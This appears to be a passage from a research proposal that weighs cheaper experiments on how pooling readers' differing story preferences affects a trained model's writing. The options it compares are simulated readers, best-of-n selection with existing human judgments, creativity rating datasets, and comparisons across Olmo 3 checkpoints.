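Three cheaper experiments could answer parts of the question. The estimates for them are as rough as those for the full versions.

| Experiment | Readers | New labels | Chat models to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core test | 240 | 31,800 | 84 |
| Six factors, 16 combinations | 960, plus 180 from the core test | 156,000 | 32 |
| Simulated readers | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Best-of-n with existing data | 60 | 3,000 | 0 |
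| Public checkpoints | 60 | 2,400 | 0 |

Simulated readers don't need to be paid, and the researchers would know their tastes exactly. A program could score each story for dread, satire and odd punctuation, and each simulated group of readers could weight these features differently and make errors at a chosen rate. The researchers could vary the number of taste groups from one to five, with two error rates and two random seeds. If pooling works as the theory predicts, the trained model's stories should become milder as the number of groups rises above two, but not as the error rate rises. The researchers could also build causes of known size into the simulation and check that a 16-run analysis recovers them.

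Chat models are poor stand-ins for real readers. After seeing five of a reader's choices, the chat models that Chung and colleagues tested predicted her other choices correctly only 55% to 56% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* also cites evidence that models instructed to adopt a viewpoint are often inconsistent or stereotyped. Any simulation of readers can show what training does to a given set of tastes, but not whether real readers have those tastes.

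Best-of-$n$ selection uses real readers' judgments and avoids training a chat model. The 6,000 judgments in Chung and colleagues' dataset include the readers' identities, so researchers could train separate reward models for groups of readers with similar tastes. An existing model would then write 100 stories for a prompt, and new readers would compare the stories that each reward model scored highest. Sixty readers making 50 comparisons each would add 3,000 labels. Selection also does much to solve the problem of equal distance, because choosing the best of $n$ outputs moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for 100 stories, whichever reward model is used.

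Selecting among the existing model's stories can't show what training would do to stories that model never writes. Chung and colleagues' passages are too short to reveal a taste for unhappy endings. Only three readers judged each pair, so most readers have no pairs in common. Researchers would have to group readers by the features of the passages they chose, which is less reliable than comparing their answers to the same questions. No reader saw a pair twice, so researchers can't use the data to separate taste from error.

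Larger datasets often lack the separate ratings from each reader that the test needs most. Ismayilzada and colleagues assembled over 200,000 human responses to more than 30 creativity tests, including poems and metaphors. Each response had at least two raters, and some had as many as 75. However, the raters scored creativity, and a reader can find a poem creative but still dislike it. The researchers also dropped raters whose scores they judged uninformative and combined the rest into one score for each response. That is good practice for measuring creativity, but it removes the differences between raters that a test of pooling would study. The original ratings would be more useful, if they survive with the raters' identities.

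An experiment on public checkpoints, the versions of an open model that its developers release after each training stage, would need no training and few new labels. Researchers could give the same prompts to every version of Olmo 3, measure the diversity of the answers, and count unhappy endings and recurring names. The choice of diversity measure may not matter much. Khoriaty and colleagues found the same loss of diversity across the training stages of an earlier model, OLMo 2, with a measure based on wording, one based on meaning, and their own, based on how hard each further answer is for a language model to predict. Sixty readers making 40 comparisons each could show whether people like the writing more or less after each stage.

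Comparing checkpoints shows the stage at which a complaint appears but not its cause, because the training method and the data usually change together from one stage to the next. Karouzos and colleagues call for experiments that change the mix of data directly. Olmo 3 is also poorly suited to testing the effect of pooling, since no panel of readers supplied its preference pairs. An open model trained on human judgments would be better, but its checkpoints would still show only the results of pooled data, because there would be no version trained on a single taste group for comparison.
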